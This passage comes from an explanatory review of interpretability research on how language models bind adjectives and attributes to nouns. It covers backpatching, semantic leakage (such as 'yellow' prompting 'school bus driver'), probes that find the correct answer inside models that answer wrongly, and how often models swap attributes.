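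Backpatching tests the timing more directly by taking the noun's vector from a later layer and inserting it at an earlier one, where the question's positions can still use it. This also raised accuracy in all three datasets, even though the vector contained nothing from outside the prompt. The model had evidently computed a more useful version of the noun, but at too late a layer.

The gains could also have come from extra processing, because the inserted vector passes through some layers a second time. To test this, Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiment with the vector frozen in every layer between the insertion point and the layer it was taken from. The gains were similar, so they came mainly from making the vector available earlier.

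The size of the gains is less certain. For each pair of questions, the researchers tried many combinations of layers and counted a success if any combination answered both questions correctly. Some of these successes will be due to luck. As a control, they added random noise to the vector, with 20 attempts for each layer, and accuracy rose only slightly. On ambiguous words, backpatching with the search raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points, but no single pair of layers achieved this for the whole dataset. Moving late vectors into the first layers often made results worse.

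The repair is not practical yet because the user would have to know which noun to change and which layers to use. Lepori and colleagues suggest building models with recurrent connections, so that early layers at later tokens can use the output of late layers at earlier tokens.

Llama 2 13B and the smaller gemma-2-2b-it showed similar results. The Gemma model has 26 layers, and context stopped mattering at around layer 10. If this cutoff comes later in deeper models, they have more layers in which to connect words.

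An adjective is unlikely to arrive late when it is right next to its noun. The cues in this study were whole sentences, often with unrelated text in between, whereas "red" in "red square" is one token from its noun, and a single head in an early layer can copy it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, most of the heads that attend from a noun to its modifier are in the first few layers. Late arrival is more plausible when the model needs several steps, as in "red and shiny square", where it may have to work out which noun "red" describes before copying it.

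### Colours that spread by association

A word can also influence the output when the model makes no mistake about what the word describes. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continues with "school bus driver". The word "yellow" makes that job more likely, although the man's favourite colour has no bearing on his job. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024).

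They wrote 109 test prompts about colours, animals, food, names and other subjects, and paired each with a control prompt that leaves out the key word, such as "He works as a". They then measured which of the two continuations was closer in meaning to the key word. Each prompt gets a score:

- 1 if the test continuation is closer
- 0 if the control continuation is closer
- 0.5 if they are equally close

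The leak rate is the average as a percentage. If the key word doesn't affect a model's output, the model should score about 50%, because either continuation is equally likely to be closer.

All 13 models, from the GPT and Llama families, had leak rates above 50%. Gonen and colleagues measured closeness in three ways, and the leak rate varied a lot between them. For GPT-4o it was 76.9% with BERT-score, 70.4% with SentenceBERT and 85.0% with OpenAI's embeddings. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also compared continuations from two of the models. Their judgements put the leak rate for Llama 3 70B Instruct at 66.7%, somewhat below the 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures.

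A leak rate of 77% does not mean that 77% of answers contain leakage. Suppose that a share p of the prompts always leak and the rest are evenly split. The leak rate L is then

L = p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 2L − 1

On this assumption, GPT-4o's three scores correspond to leakage in 54%, 41% and 70% of the prompts. The measure also leaves out how much closer the test continuation is, so a slight shift in meaning counts as much as an absurd one.

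In the Llama family, models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than their base versions. Llama 3 8B's leak rate, measured with BERT-score, rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards specific answers over bland ones, and that words from the prompt are an easy way to add specific detail.

In the example closest to a misplaced modifier, an adjective describing a pan influenced the food in a recipe. When a user wanted to cook with a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes. With a white pan it suggested chicken alfredo, and with a red one it used tomatoes, peppers and paprika far more often. After the researchers removed phrases like "blue pan" from the recipes, the leak rate across five colours was 74%, 58% or 74%, depending on the measure.

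GPT-4o may still represent the pan as blue without representing the food as necessarily blue. The study did not include questions about the pan or examine the model's vectors, so "blue" could have leaked into other words' vectors or just made blueberries a more likely topic. It is also debatable whether the recipe is an error. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as a stronger connection than one would expect in natural text, but they measure it against a prompt without the key word. People who have just read about a blue pan might also think of blueberries more often than usual.

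### Smaller models and the limits of the measure

Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, tested four Qwen2.5 models and added 720 prompts about colour. Most put one of 33 colours into a fixed template. Some templates call for a completion that isn't a colour, as in "He likes red. He works as a". Others call for a second colour, as when the prompt mentions white clouds and the model must say what colour a fence is. The remaining 60 prompts use names and set expressions, such as seeing the world through rose-coloured glasses.

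| Model size | Leak rate, BERT-score | Leak rate, SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| 3 billion | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 7 billion | 73.4% | 66.4% |

The smallest model leaked least, as Smilga had expected, but the largest did not leak most. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to repeat words from the prompt. Given a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, for example, it described the candles as "tangerine orange" too. When both the prompt and the answer involved a colour, its leak rate as measured by BERT-score was 84.4%, compared with 58.4% for the 7-billion model.

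Smilga predicted that prompts calling for a second colour after the first would cause the most leakage, since a model can simply repeat the colour. On average, however, prompts that called for something other than a colour had the highest leak rate, at 74.3% with BERT-score, compared with 67.4% for colour followed by colour and 64.0% for names and expressions.

The examples also raise doubts about what the measure detects. After "The house was painted green", one model wrote that a woman saw a "green house". This correctly refers to the same house, but the measure counts it as leakage because it is close in meaning to "green". A model could therefore bind every adjective correctly and still have a high leak rate. The smallest model avoided leakage by ignoring the context, continuing several versions of this prompt with "tree in the yard" whatever the colour of the house, so a low leak rate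 is possible even if a model binds no adjectives correctly.

### Correct information and a wrong answer

Semantic leakage studies compare texts, so they cannot show that a model's vectors held the right information. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) looked inside 16 open models for cases where that information was present but the answer was wrong. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. The researchers trained a linear probe to read the correct action from the vector at the end of the question.

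For the 14 models that made enough mistakes to measure, the probe found the correct action in about 32% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight listed actions. In OPT-1.3B the probe was right in 65% of the model's errors, while in the weakest models it did no better than chance. When the researchers kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question, the probe's reading generally changed to match the new noun, so it was not just detecting which actions the list contained.

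They then pushed the final vector away from the action the model had named and towards the one the probe had found. In a version with six pairs, accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B went from 32.3% to 75.2%. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected far fewer errors. Unlike the repair of GPT-2 Medium's attention, this one did not require knowing the right answer to the prompt.

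In these cases, the model must have stored the pair and retrieved at least part of it, because the information had reached the final position. It is unknown why the model still answered incorrectly. A learned association with the noun is an unlikely explanation, since the actions were random. When a later instruction had changed the pair, the probe did barely better than chance on the model's errors, so those failures probably happened earlier.

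### How often models swap attributes now

A swap, or misbinding, is an error in which the model gives one thing an attribute that belongs to another. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates these errors from others in models that interpret images. If the model gets the colour of one person's shirt wrong in a picture of several people in a row, the answer counts as misbinding only if someone else in the picture is wearing the colour the model gave. Most tests with text do not make this distinction.

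Bogdan and Lindsey's experiment measures swaps, because they discarded every answer that was not one of the two objects in the text. Most of the models were almost perfect on separate sentences such as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food". Errors were common only in sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where two statements share one object. A model can score 75% on those sentences by storing one statement per object and guessing the other, so a score up to that level is not good evidence of understanding. The test required an immediate answer, and Bogdan and Lindsey expect that a model reasoning step by step would often rewrite the sentence as two separate ones.

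Longer lists are harder, at least for small open models. In the test with eight pairs, accuracy ranged from 10.9% for Pythia-410M to 97.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) varied the number of pairs for 30 open models and recorded the point at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's score with a single pair. The median was 3 pairs for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Both studies count any wrong action as an error, even one that was not in the list, so their error rates are upper limits on the rate of swaps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that retrieval by position is unreliable in the middle of a list.

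With long documents, other errors can be far more common than swaps. *The Rarity Blind Spot* (2025) tested whether models can pick out the features that distinguish one document from others. With 40 documents, 1.89% of the features that Gemini 2.5 Flash listed came from the wrong document. Another 75.9% came from the right document but were not distinctive.

None of these tests isolates adjectives that stand before their nouns. The lists pair nouns with actions arbitrarily, so the model cannot use grammar or meaning to connect them, and the action comes after the noun. They are a reasonable guide to how well a model finds one pair among many once it has stored them all, but a much weaker guide to whether it attaches "blue" to "circle" in the first place, which should be easier because the words are adjacent.

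In questions about three coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium often gave another object's colour, but four of the five newer models that Hanna and colleagues tested were wrong at most 12% of the time. Simple colour swaps are therefore rare in some open models with no more than 8 billion parameters. The scores do not show whether a wrong answer occurred because the colour never reached its noun or because the model stored it and failed to retrieve it.
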